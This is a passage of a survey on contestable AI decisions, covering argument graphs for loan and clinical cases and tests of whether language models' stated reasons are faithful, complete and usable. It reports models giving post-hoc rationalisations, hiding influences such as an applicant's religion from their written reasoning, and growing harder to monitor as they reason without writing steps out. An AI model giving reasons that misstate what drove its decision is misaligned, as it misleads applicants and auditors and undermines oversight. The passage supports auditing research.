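Yin, Potyka and colleagues give each link between arguments a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies the strength of the argument it carries. A base score represents how far to believe an argument, and a weight represents how relevant it is to the next one. In a film recommender, for example, the base scores might come from reviews, and the weights might reflect how much the viewer cares about acting or writing. They define the contestability problem as working backwards from a chosen strength for an argument to weights that produce it.

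The method measures how much the result would change if each weight changed slightly, adjusts the weights accordingly, and repeats until the result reaches the target. In the loan case, both links start with a weight of 1. Increasing the low-income weight slightly raises "refuse" by 0.4 times the increase, while increasing the weight of the raise slightly lowers it by 0.3 times the increase. Halving the low-income weight lowers "refuse" to 0.4, as the stale-figure objection did.

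Both changes bring the score to 0.4, but the objection corrects a fact about one applicant, while halving the weight keeps that fact and makes low income matter half as much. For a bank, that is a change of policy. A viewer who wants better film suggestions can set the weights however she likes. A bank could use the same method to start from a refusal and search for weights that produce it, and the resulting graph would be a post-hoc rationalisation even though its arithmetic was correct. Rago and colleagues cautioned in 2016 that working back from a wanted result is undesirable where manipulation could be a problem. An auditor could guard against this by checking that the weights were set before the application arrived.

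Yin, Potyka and colleagues tested their method on artificial graphs that imitate recommender systems and small neural networks. The method reached its targets efficiently, but the tests did not measure whether those targets were good.

### Correcting one case or every case

In Freedman and colleagues' system, a successful objection corrects only one output. The system writes a new graph for each applicant, so the next one with an outdated income figure may have to make the same objection again. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) call this local contestation in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*. They propose ArgEval, a system that also allows global contestation, in which an objection to one case can improve the decisions in others.

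ArgEval prepares its arguments before any case arrives. A language model reads the policy documents, lists the available decisions, and builds a general argument graph for each. Each argument has a condition for when it applies. For example, one argument against brain surgery applies only if the tumour involves a critical area or the patient scores below 50 on a standard scale of daily functioning. When a case arrives, the model extracts the relevant facts, the software removes every argument whose condition the case doesn't meet, and DF-QuAD scores the remaining arguments. A bank could add a general argument that any income figure older than a documented raise is out of date, and later applicants would benefit without having to ask.

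Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using four clinical guidelines. They made up 360 patients by combining values for age, tumour location and three other characteristics. For each patient, an algorithm based on an oncologist's advice labelled each of nine treatments as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended. Their main measure is the share of ArgEval's scores that match these labels. This measure is lenient because the score ranges for the labels overlap, and a score of exactly 0.5 would match all three.

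The results depended heavily on the configuration. With one language model, the eight versions of ArgEval matched between 44 and 85 per cent of the labels, compared with 88 per cent for the same model prompted directly. With another model, they matched between 63 and 88 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for direct prompting. The wide spread is probably because a flaw in a general graph affects every patient the graph applies to.

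For the contestation test, Dejl and colleagues chose a version with middling results and corrected its advice for a single patient. It had ranked a strong course of radiotherapy too high, so they slightly adjusted the scores of the arguments for and against it until the total fell just below 0.5. It had also not treated a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, as ruling out surgery, so they clarified two of the descriptions that the model uses to extract facts. The match rate across all 360 patients rose from 80.1 to 87.8 per cent.

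After a few edits, the system performed as well as the same model asked directly, while generating about a tenth as much text. This is a good result, but it comes from a single case study, and the invented patients made it easier for a correction to spread. A third of them had tumours in the thalamus, so one clearer description could change the advice on surgery for 120 patients at once. That description fixed a medical misunderstanding, whereas the new scores are just numbers that gave the right answer for one patient and happened to work for the others too. A careless or self-interested edit would spread just as far, so a bank that allowed global contestation would need to control who can make changes and test each one on past cases.

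### Turning written reasons into a graph

Most reasons for decisions are already written in prose. In *The Argument is the Explanation*, Cakar and Kristensson (2025) convert such prose into an argument graph so that software can check it. Like Babic and colleagues, they would hold AI systems to the same standard as people, who are expected to give arguments that others can verify.

Their software first finds the statements in a text that make a claim or give a reason. It then classifies the link between each pair of statements as support, attack or neither. On a standard collection of student essays, the first step scored 94.4 out of 100 when counted word by word, using F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Requiring the exact start and end of each statement reduced this to 87.0. The second step is harder. On a collection of about 290 short texts, a fine-tuned version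 of GPT-4.1 scored 81 out of 100, and the much smaller model they deployed scored 79.

The deployed model missed about 30 per cent of the attacks, which matter most to someone contesting a decision. If it had missed the raise in the loan case, "refuse" would have scored 0.9 instead of 0.6. It also wrongly linked about 19 per cent of the unrelated pairs. Long documents could contain many such errors, since 100 statements make 9,900 ordered pairs. If 200 of these were real links and the error rate stayed the same, the model would add about 1,800 false ones. Cakar and Kristensson reduce the number of pairs by comparing only statements from nearby sections, but this could miss an objection that appears far from the claim it attacks.

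The researchers demonstrated the system on a risk assessment written by a team of AI agents. They picked statements from it by hand, wrote facts that contradicted them, and added these facts to the graph. The software found the contradictions, which shows that the mechanism works, but the researchers planted the errors themselves and don't report how often it flagged correct statements. Even a perfect graph would not show how a decision was made if the stated reasons were made up afterwards.

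### Whether contestable AI needs argumentation

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system is contestable only if it can explain itself, the challenger has grounds for the challenge, the two can interact, and the system can correct whatever the challenge exposes. It also argues that most current AI is too static to meet these requirements, and that computational argumentation is ideally suited to meeting them.

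Leofante and colleagues give the example of a lender that lends only to people in continuous employment and counts any career break as an interruption. An applicant refused because she took parental leave could object to the refusal, to how the rules treated her leave, or to the whole policy. If the lender tells her only that a career break counted against her, she can dispute little more than that fact. If it shows her the rules, she can argue that they are biased against parents, and the lender can add an exception for parental leave. They also criticise counterfactual explanations, which show people what recourse they have, as one-off messages that reveal little of the reasoning.

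The four requirements are convincing, but they don't establish that contestable AI *needs* argumentation. The lender in the example uses three if-then rules, and a programmer could add the exception for parental leave without an argument graph. One could defend the claim by counting a rule with exceptions as a form of argumentation, and Dung did prove that several major systems for reasoning with exceptions are special cases of his framework. But that makes the claim much weaker, since a good deal of ordinary rule-based software would then count as argumentation. Argument graphs clearly offer a standard way to add an objection and recompute the result, which is a reason to use them even if other methods could do the same job.

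Alternatively, the system can present several hypotheses with the evidence for and against each, and let a person decide without a recommendation. Tim Miller proposed this in 2023 under the name Evaluative AI, because people who receive a recommendation with an explanation tend either to follow it too readily or to dismiss it without much thought. A loan officer might see the evidence that the applicant can repay, that she can't, and that her file is out of date. One existing version calculates how strongly each piece of evidence favours or opposes a hypothesis, and another has a language model present the evidence in conversation.

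The two approaches are now converging. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, proposes argument graphs as the basis for Evaluative AI. In its example, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, which support or attack treatments. The calculation ranks antiviral drugs and antibiotics equally at 0.40, ahead of a bronchodilator at 0.31. The paper presents the ranking as the system's preferences and leaves the decision to the doctor. But a ranked list looks much like a recommendation, and this one could mislead because all three treatments finished below their starting score of 0.5. The evidence counted against each of them, including the two ranked first.

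Evaluative AI also changes what an auditor has to examine. If a loan officer reads the arguments for and against a loan and then refuses it, the graph records the arguments she saw but not her reasons for refusing. She would have to write those down, and the auditor would have to check them as well.

### Where the arguments and scores come from

The step that combines the arguments is faithful by construction, because the result follows from the graph and anyone can recompute it. As Freedman and colleagues point out, an answer given after a chain of thought may not follow from that reasoning in the same way. However, the arguments and scores that a language model puts into the graph are not guaranteed to be faithful, and the graph doesn't show why the model gave one argument 0.8 and another 0.6.

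A factor that appears in none of the arguments can still affect the decision through those numbers. Suppose a model scores the low-income argument at 0.8 for applicants from poor postcodes and at 0.5 for others with the same income. With the raise argument scored at 0.6, "refuse" gets 0.6 for an applicant from a poor postcode and 0.45 for one from elsewhere. The first is refused and the second approved, although both graphs contain the same arguments and neither includes a postcode. Each applicant could recompute her own result and find no mistake.

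To make the inputs easier to check, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, propose linking every argument to the passage it came from, so that an auditor can spot one that the model invented. This helps auditors check facts but not scores, which have no source passage. The proposal leaves open whether checking and correcting the arguments would take people longer than doing the work themselves.

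ArgEval also narrows what an auditor has to check, because it sets its scores before processing any application. These scores are the same for every applicant, so they can't depend on one person's postcode, and the auditor can concentrate on the general graphs, the conditions, and the facts the model extracts from each file. If a system writes and scores new arguments for each case, the auditor has to test the model itself, for example by changing only the postcode in an application and checking whether any scores change.

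## Tests of whether stated reasons produced the decision

An auditor can test the faithfulness of stated reasons by changing only the postcode in a loan application, running it again and comparing the two decisions. If the decision changes but neither set of reasons mentions the postcode, the reasons omit a factor that affected the decision. The auditor can also change something the reasons do mention, such as the applicant's income, and see whether the decision changes. In an early example from 2023, Turpin and colleagues hid cues in questions and found that language models often relied on them without mentioning them in their written reasoning.

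*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation by a test. Researchers add one factor to the prompt and check whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the factor. The explanation is faithful unless it omits a factor that changed the decision or cites one that made no difference.

However, it is weaker evidence of a fault if changing a cited factor leaves the decision the same. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who earns under 1,000 euros a month and, separately, anyone with two recent defaults. If an applicant has both problems, raising their income above 1,000 euros leaves the refusal in place, even if the system relied on both rules. Under the policy in the earlier loan example, which requires both conditions for a refusal, the same change should reverse the decision. The auditor therefore has to know the rule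 to tell how the decision should change.

### A worked test on loan decisions

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven language models as loan officers, recruiters and university admissions officers. For loans they used 2,500 synthetic applications. Their test of whether religion affected one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, went like this:

1. A second language model read 30 of the applications and suggested features that might influence a decision, including religion.
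2. For each application, a language model wrote two versions that differed by a single sentence about the applicant's religion.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 approved or rejected each version and wrote out its reasoning.
4. The researchers counted the pairs in which the two decisions differed. If religion had no effect, about half of these should favour each version.
5. Another language model checked whether the reasoning in those pairs cited religion as a reason. The researchers treated an influence as hidden if no more than 30 per cent of the responses cited it.

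Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, an imbalance that would occur by chance about once in a million tries. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair, it treated a debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it rejected the applicant, but treated the same ratio as outweighed by creditworthiness when it approved the applicant. The reasons in either response would look sensible to someone who hadn't seen the other.

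A single flipped pair, however, is weak evidence that religion changed the decision. The published figures imply about 350 flipped pairs, of which roughly 220 favoured the minority-religion version and 130 favoured the other. If those 130 are due to chance, then about 130 of the 220 probably are too, which leaves only about 90 pairs in which religion made the difference. The test shows that the system responds to religion, but a rejected applicant can't use it to prove that religion decided her own case.

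To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or penalise certain features, sometimes secretly and sometimes openly. The method flagged 34 of the 40 secret biases and, correctly, none of the 40 that the model stated in its reasoning. But it can only find influences that a person or a model suggests. The two versions of an application may also differ in unintended ways, and a quality check removed 42 per cent of the candidate features for this reason. Not every hidden influence is improper. Two of the models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, and a bank might or might not be willing to defend that preference.

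### Changing a step in the reasoning

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) changes the stated reasons. An AI agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answers a question and writes out its reasoning in steps. Another model replaces the first step with one that contradicts it, and the agent continues from the replacement to a second answer. A third model rates the similarity of the two answers from 0 to 1, and the faithfulness score is 1 minus that rating. An agent that gives the same answer both times scores near 0.

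| Subject | Average faithfulness score | Answers counted as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

In one case, the agent had to start from the premise that people are not causing global warming. Its final answer still had a similarity of 0.97 to the original answer. Khanzadeh concludes that the agent already had the expected answer and that its written reasoning was a post-hoc rationalisation.

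The figures are best read as a demonstration. The setup describes 500 questions, but the results describe an audit of 30 reasoning traces, too few to produce rates of 92 and 96 per cent, which would need at least 35 in total. The low scores may also have a more innocent explanation. Khanzadeh notes that the agent often spots the contradiction in a later step and returns to its original view. If it writes this correction down, its reasoning does account for its answer, but the score still treats the reasoning as unfaithful because it measures only whether the answer changed.

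In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) insert flawed reasoning into a model's output and let the model continue. To pass, the model must change its position in either the reasoning or the answer, but it may depart from the flawed reasoning afterwards if it points out the flaw. They tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 7,186 problems, and 49.7 per cent of the outputs failed, mostly because the model changed its position without explanation.

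Failures were most common in maths and code, and less common in legal questions and reviews of scientific papers. Khanzadeh's agent, however, did best in maths. The studies used different models and pass marks, so neither reliably shows where reasoning is generally faithful. Han and colleagues also found that accuracy was only weakly related to faithfulness once they controlled for the model and the task. An auditor therefore can't assume that the stated reasons are the real ones just because the decisions are usually correct.

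Tests that edit a model's reasoning require the model to write that reasoning out. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that monitoring is becoming more difficult. A Chinese news report on the same research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes frontier models that increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

### AI judges and misleading labels

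A model's explanation can also change to fit a label unrelated to the evidence. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) studied five small language models that judged which of two summaries was better. In most experiments, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, so the correct verdict was a tie. The researchers labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by older software, swapped the labels, or added a credible but meaningless badge.

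The labels affected the explanations even when the verdict stayed the same. About 43 per cent of the explanations for unchanged verdicts echoed the label with Mistral-7B, and 25 to 35 per cent did with Llama-3.1-8B. The share was no more than about 10 per cent for the other three models.

Tapwal and colleagues compared three ways of prompting the judges. With a direct prompt, the judge is told to give a verdict and a brief explanation. With a criterion prompt, it is told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before it decides. With an evidence-first prompt, it must first write notes on each criterion, with quotations, which it cannot change later. It must then base its scores and verdict only on those notes.

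The table gives the range across the five models. For the third column, the judges ruled on summaries with swapped labels and then learned the correct labels. For the last column, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text.

| Prompt | Ties when the judge saw no labels | Verdicts changed after the correction | Shift towards the padded summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Almost none | 76–85% | 4–11 points |
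| Criterion | 71–84% | 76–82% | 9–14 points |
| Evidence-first | 82–94% | 5–22% | 0–2 points |

The criterion prompt made judges much better at recognising ties but barely reduced reversals. It also made them more susceptible to padding than the direct prompt did. A similar test with more assertive wording had much the same result. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency lead judges to reward a confident tone too much.

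The evidence-first prompt sharply reduced both effects. Ties could explain some of this stability, because a judge that declares a tie has no preference to reverse. Locking the evidence probably also helped, because judges given the criterion prompt declared ties in most unlabelled cases too, yet still changed about four in five verdicts after the correction.

Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that their study has limits. They tested only summarisation, gave no confidence intervals and did not measure how much results vary between random seeds. Their measures of explanations may also depend on the scoring software. A judge could ignore every label and still give false reasons, so passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and much stronger ones may behave differently.

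### Whether unfaithful reasons still have audit value

In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers give language models too much credit for plausible reasons. The paper concerns models that account for human choices, but much of its argument also applies to AI decisions. Wang distinguishes predicting a choice and writing a plausible rationale for it from explaining it, which requires evidence that the account reflects what produced the choice.

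Suppose a model predicts that someone will turn down a gamble and writes that she cares more about losses than gains. She might instead turn it down because she dislikes risk in general or because she compared the average payouts. Wang would test the model's explanation by changing the reference point or the way the gamble frames gains and losses. He would also check that a program that only writes reasons for known choices couldn't pass the same test. Passing would support the model's explanations only for the kind of choice and the people tested. By this standard, the bank's letter in the postcode example is a rationale rather than an explanation.

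One objection is that people's accounts of their own choices are unreliable too. Wang replies that this is a reason for caution, since psychologists treat such accounts as data that need checking.

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) accept in *Follow the Norm* that a model's reasons may be unfaithful, but think auditors should examine them anyway. They draw on Mark Bovens's description of accountability as a relationship in which someone explains and justifies their conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment. The forum judges the account it receives because it can't observe the process behind it. On this view, even reasons composed after the decision can reveal which norms a system reproduces and help auditors trace those norms to its training.

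To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three models on social norms about fairness and cheating, or on an inverted, self-serving version of those norms, and then gave them dilemmas such as whether to reveal that executives had intervened improperly in a decision. Human coders read 20 responses from each version of each model under each type of instruction. Without special instructions, the original LLaMA-3.2-11B cited safety rules for about 40 per cent of its choices and moral principles for another 40 per cent. After the inverted training, it cited self-interest, such as protecting a reputation, in 85 per cent of its justifications. When it was given an instruction that stressed honesty and fairness, it cited moral principles in all of them.

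Stated reasons can serve several audit purposes even if they did not produce the decision. A developer can compare a model's justifications before and after a change in its training or instructions, and treat a marked shift as a warning. An auditor can check the stated facts against the file and the stated rule against the policy, and can hold the bank to that rule in later cases. A refused applicant has a specific claim to dispute.

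But an auditor can't use the stated reasons to find an influence that they omit, such as religion in the loan test, to predict how that influence will affect the next applicant, or to determine what needs repair after a bad decision. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reading a system's rationale partly because the same act, such as concealing information, can stem from professional compliance or from self-preservation. But if the system may have composed the rationale afterwards, it is evidence of how the system justifies concealing information, not of why it did so.

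In a separate test, 63.4 per cent of responses from the LLaMA model with inverted training broke the reference norm but were internally consistent. Nguyen and colleagues point out that consistent reasons for a harmful act are harder to contest than muddled ones, so they can make an auditor's job more difficult. Wang's caution is compatible with Nguyen and colleagues' defence if auditors treat stated reasons as claims to check and look elsewhere for evidence of what produced the decision.

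### Whether structure raises faithfulness

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on tasks where a written structure fully determines the answer. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight checklist items with set weights true or false, and then gives a score. The researchers change some of the marks, show the model the edited checklist and ask for the score again. Because the score follows from the marks and weights, they know exactly what the new score should be.

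On a fact-checking task, the models' verdicts agreed with their own checklists 72 per cent of the time on average, but only 49 per cent of the time both before and after an edit to the checklist. The drop was larger when the biggest model, Qwen3-235B, traced short computer programs. Its output matched its own trace in 74 per cent of cases, but in only 16 per cent both before and after an edit to the trace. The model could probably work out the output directly from the code and ignore the edited trace. This may help accuracy, but a person who edits the trace can't count on changing the result.

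The models were generally more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected an error. This is a problem for applicants who contest a decision over a factual error, because they are asking for a correction.

Stronger instructions gave mixed results. Prompting Qwen-3 8B to treat the structure as the ultimate truth raised the share of cases that agreed before and after an edit from 52 to 63 per cent in chemistry but lowered it from 31 to 21 per cent in fact-checking. Training the model to follow edits raised the chemistry figure to 73 per cent but left fact-checking at 29 per cent, even though the model became much more accurate at that task.

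The most effective change was to have an ordinary program, not the model, compute the decision. When Somov and colleagues had models pass their checklists to such a program, the gap between agreement before an edit and agreement that persisted after it fell below 3 percentage points in most cases. They infer that much of the original gap came from difficulty with the calculation, although in the code task the models seem to have bypassed the trace. Argument graphs likewise leave the final calculation to software.

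Testing individual reasons can also help. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) compares two systems for assessing money-laundering alerts: one retrieves evidence and writes reasons, and the other also checks what would change the decision. The second system scored 0.76 on a test of whether its reasons changed appropriately when a piece of evidence was removed, against 0.57 for retrieval alone. By contrast, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that guiding models with a rationale made their explanations more like human ones but less faithful, although larger models gave more faithful explanations.

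Labelled parts make unfaithful reasons easier to test for, because an auditor who knows the rule can change one fact and work out what the decision should be. They don't make reasons faithful by themselves, and the gains in faithfulness came mainly from controls on the process, such as computing the decision from the stated parts or locking the evidence before the verdict. An auditor still has to compare the checklists from paired applications to find out whether religion influenced how a model filled them in.

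## Tests of whether stated reasons are complete and usable

A bank can give an applicant a real reason for a refusal and leave out another that would have been enough by itself. The bank in the earlier example has separate rules against low incomes and repeated defaults. If its letter to an applicant with both problems mentions only her income, she may find a better-paid job and apply again, and the bank will still refuse her because of the defaults. The first letter was true and might have passed every test of faithfulness, so detecting the omission requires a different kind of test. Researchers published several such tests between September and November 2026.

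### Correct decisions with incomplete grounds

*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models state all the grounds that written rules require. In its opening example, two responses reject the same insurance claim. One rejects it because the claimant missed a deadline, and overlooks a valid waiver of that deadline. The other recognises the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy doesn't cover the loss. A test that marks only the answers would score both the same. But a claimant who received the first set of reasons could successfully contest the deadline by producing the waiver, and the claim would still fail because the policy doesn't cover the loss.

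The benchmark has four tasks: answering questions about how a policy applies, deciding what a contract implies, applying administrative regulations, and checking whether basketball transactions comply with a rule manual. Some prompts contain only the relevant rules and evidence. Others add passages that look relevant but aren't, or leave the relevant passages inside a longer document. Six models from the Qwen, gpt-oss and DeepSeek families each answered 904 prompts 16 times, for a total of 86,784 responses.

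A language model then extracted the grounds from each response's written reasoning, with instructions not to fill gaps or correct mistakes. An ordinary program made five checks comparing these grounds with a reference that the six models were not given. The checks are illustrated here with the insurance claim.

| Check | What the response must do | A failure in the insurance case |
|---|---|---|
| Rule use | Base each judgement on the rule that governs it | It judges the deadline without using the clause on waivers. |
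| Condition | Judge every required condition correctly | It never considers whether the policy covers the loss. |
| Evidence | Support each judgement with the facts supplied | It infers the waiver from a letter that doesn't mention one. |
| Aggregation | Combine the judgements as the rules prescribe | It accepts the waiver but still rejects the claim as late. |
| Outcome | Reach the correct decision | It approves the claim. |

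Zhao and colleagues call this whole chain of support a "warrant", a term Toulmin used more narrowly for a general rule. They count a warrant as incomplete if any check fails, so "incomplete" covers false statements as well as missing ones.

On average, 40.2 per cent of the correct answers had incomplete grounds. The figure ranged from 24.8 per cent for the larger Qwen model, which was also the most accurate, to 76.7 per cent for the smaller DeepSeek model. Both DeepSeek models answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, and without them the average falls to 29 per cent. Failure to use the governing rule contributed most. Failure to spell out how judgements fit together contributed less, since ignoring the aggregation check lowers the six-model average only to 35.7 per cent.

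The automatic labels are probably too strict. When people reviewed 360 responses, they agreed with 84.2 per cent of the labels. They accepted 92.7 per cent of the responses labelled complete, but only 78.5 per cent of the responses they considered complete had been labelled that way. If the same error rates held among the correct answers, the average share with incomplete grounds would be about 29 per cent instead of 40. The models also weren't always asked for every ground, so some might have stated more if asked.

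A response can also fail because it stops early. One unmet condition may be enough to reject a claim, but the response must still include the other required judgements to pass the benchmark. The person whose claim was rejected needs these more than a reader who only wants to know whether the decision was right, since a single decisive ground would settle that.

### A true reason that gives no recourse

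*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives an example from American public housing. Federal rules bar a family if its net assets exceed $100,000 or if it owns a home suitable for it to live in. The family in the example is barred on both grounds. Given the rules and the application, the language model Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the family's assets were over the limit and cited the right regulation. But if the family reduces its assets below the limit and reapplies, the rules still require a refusal because of the home.

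Arunkumar calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while the person's request stays the same. The request must stay the same because a student who can't get one grant might qualify for another kind of aid, which would be a different request.

The policy itself determines which explanations pass. Call a set of facts a reason if those facts guarantee a refusal whatever else changes, and no smaller part of the set does. The family has two reasons, each consisting of one fact: its assets and its home. Let C be the cited facts that the applicant could change without asking for something else. The explanation gives recourse exactly when

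C ∩ R ≠ ∅ for every reason R,

which means that the cited facts must touch every independent reason. If they miss one, all the facts in that reason stay as they were and the refusal stands. Conversely, if no change to the cited facts can reverse the refusal, the remaining facts must be enough to guarantee it, so they contain a reason that the explanation missed.

A letter that works under one policy can fail under another. For example, an applicant with a low income, two defaults and high debts might apply to three banks with different rules.

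| The bank refuses | Reasons | Letter cites income | Letter cites defaults | Letter cites both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners with two defaults | {income, defaults} | Recourse | Recourse | Recourse |
| All low earners, and everyone with two defaults | {income}, {defaults} | None | None | Recourse |
| Low earners with two defaults, and low earners with high debts | {income, defaults}, {income, debts} | Recourse | None | Recourse |

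At the third bank, a letter about income is incomplete because it leaves out the defaults and the debts, but it is still usable because a higher income would override both. Arunkumar found that 23 per cent of the explanations that gave recourse were incomplete, so an auditor has to check completeness and usability separately.

The condition also matters to someone who contests a decision. Suppose the second bank's letter cites only the defaults, and the applicant proves that they belong to someone else with the same name. The bank can still refuse her because of her income. A complete letter would have let her decide at the start whether the challenge was worth making.

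To find out how often explanations fail in this way, Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules into programs. Four control access to documents, code and computing resources, and three determine eligibility for American food assistance, public housing and student aid. Each program can calculate every reason for a refusal. In six of the seven systems, citing a single reason gave no recourse in at least 95 per cent of the refusals that had two or more. The exception was a set of permissions for a code-sharing site, where all the reasons involved the user's role and citing any one of them was enough. These percentages give equal weight to every combination of facts, however rare, so they don't show how many real applicants have several grounds against them.

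Twenty language models then explained 420 refusals, half of them from cases with several reasons. Across all prompt variations, the study scored 141,750 explanations. A language model identified the facts that each explanation cited, and the program worked out whether changing them could reverse the decision. Arunkumar checked 200 of these extractions by hand and reached the same verdict on recourse in 95 per cent of them.

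### Whether AI judges can find the gaps

An auditor facing thousands of letters may want software to find the ones with incomplete reasons. AUROC is a common measure of how well the software does this. It is the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen complete set of reasons a higher score than a randomly chosen incomplete set, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gets 50 per cent, and a perfect checker gets 100.

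Zhao and colleagues tested 17 existing evaluators, most of them language models prompted to act as judges. Each received the question, the written reasoning and the decision, but not the reference grounds. When all the answers were correct, the best evaluator scored 57.69 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.19 per cent across all the answers but only 53.44 per cent on the correct ones. It apparently spotted many wrong answers, which never count as complete, but could hardly tell whether a correct answer had complete grounds. Llama-3.1-70B approved nearly everything, so it caught only 11 per cent of the correct answers with incomplete grounds.

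These judges' instructions allowed harmless omissions, but the benchmark's labels required every ground in the reference. Part of the poor result may therefore reflect different standards for what counts as a fault.

Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters on the labels. It reached 69.24 per cent among correct answers, compared with 58.87 per cent when they trained it only on whether answers were correct. Even the better version missed about two thirds of the incomplete cases at the chosen cut-off and wrongly flagged about one in six complete ones. An auditor could use it to decide which files to read first, but not to certify that a bank's letters are complete.

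Checks of correctness did no better at finding letters that give no recourse. Arunkumar tested whether explanations were more likely to give recourse if they named a reason the rules had really triggered. For refusals with several reasons, this check had an AUROC of 49 per cent, no better than guessing. For refusals with a single reason, where the applicant needs only that reason, it reached 93 per cent for the smaller models. Of the 17,859 explanations that stated at least one of several reasons in full, 37 per cent would have left the person refused.

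Arunkumar gave three language models the rules, the case and an explanation, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5. Changing the question made a large difference to how well the ratings separated explanations that gave recourse from those that didn't. This table shows the results for two of the ratings.

| Judge | "Are the reasons true?" | "Would changing exactly these facts get the request approved?" |
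|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 62% | 97% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 57% | 92% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56% | 67% |

When asked whether the reasons were true, all three judges gave at least 84 per cent of the explanations a 4 or 5. These scores weren't unreasonable, since most of the reasons were true, but they couldn't reveal the fault. The question about consequences could reveal it, although one judge was still too weak to answer reliably. Before using an AI judge, an auditor should try it on cases where a program has worked out the right answer.

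A strong judge might also do well with messier rules, but neither study tested this. Arunkumar's systems use a short list of facts, each with a few possible values, so working out the consequence of a change is fairly manageable. Zhao and colleagues' evaluators worked with contracts and rule manuals, but nobody asked them about the consequences of a change.

### Which models give enough reasons

The models that wrote the explanations varied even more than the judges. By default, Arunkumar asked them for two to four sentences for an audit log. In the refusals chosen because they had several reasons, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave recourse 99 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for Gemma-3-12B. Models of similar size could also differ greatly, with Gemma-4-31B at 97 per cent and Qwen3-32B at 54 per cent.

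All groups did worse as the number of independent reasons increased. The table shows how often their explanations gave recourse. "Reasoning on" means the model worked through the problem before writing the explanation.

| Independent reasons | Small open models | Small open models told to name every rule | Four open models, reasoning on | Five frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
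| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The bottom row comes from only 34 cases, but the decline is consistent. Applicants with four separate problems are the most likely to waste several attempts, and they are also the most likely to get too few reasons from even the best models.

Simply telling the models to name every rule raised the score of every open model that had been below 90 per cent, by between 14 and 61 percentage points. But asking for exactly what the person would need to change made almost no difference to the three models that Arunkumar tried it on, presumably because their advice covered only the reasons they had already identified.

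Small models also usually gave more recourse when they wrote to the applicant without a length limit than when they wrote a short note for the log. In a closer test of three of these models, writing to the applicant within the old sentence limit changed little, while removing the limit added 10 to 25 points. A bank that fits every refusal into a standard paragraph may therefore be causing some of the omissions. American credit law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, but this doesn't solve the problem if several lesser reasons would each be enough to refuse.

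A language model that writes the explanation also needs to see the policy. When Gemma-4-31B saw the application and the decision but not the policy, its score fell from 97 to 58 per cent, and from 100 to 15 per cent in the housing cases. An organisation that asks a language model to explain another system's decisions should be able to show the auditor what information the model received.

### Deriving the reasons from the rules

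If a program can calculate the reasons, a language model only has to put them into prose. In Arunkumar's tests, three small models gave recourse in 23 to 40 per cent of cases by default, and averaged 95 per cent when the program supplied a full list of reasons.

Most organisations write their rules in prose, so someone has to translate them first. (Other researchers have used the same approach to check real welfare notices against the law.) *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system that translates the rules of clinical trials. It reads a trial's entry criteria and a patient's record, and decides whether the patient may take part.

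VERDICT sets four requirements for an accountable decision. The decision needs a verified rationale, so that a reader can check the stated reasoning against the process that produced it. It must list its assumptions, separating known facts from guesses. It must apply the same policy in the same way to the same facts. Finally, it must state its pivotal conditions, the smallest changes that would reverse it.

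The system works in four steps:

1. A language model breaks the trial's criteria into separate conditions, such as a minimum age or a diagnosis, and records how they combine.
2. It looks up each condition in the patient's record. If the record is silent, it applies a stated policy on missing information, and if the policy doesn't help either, it marks the condition as unresolved.
3. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, makes the decision. The patient is eligible if the known values are compatible with the criteria.
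4. A related program finds the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision, and a language model writes up the result.

An unresolved condition doesn't count against the patient, because the solver can assume the value that would make the patient eligible and report that it did so. Like the default for ties in an argument graph, this rule puts the burden of proof on one side. It suits a first screening, where a doctor will confirm the details later. A bank might prefer the opposite default and refuse anyone whose file has a gap, and its applicants would need to know this.

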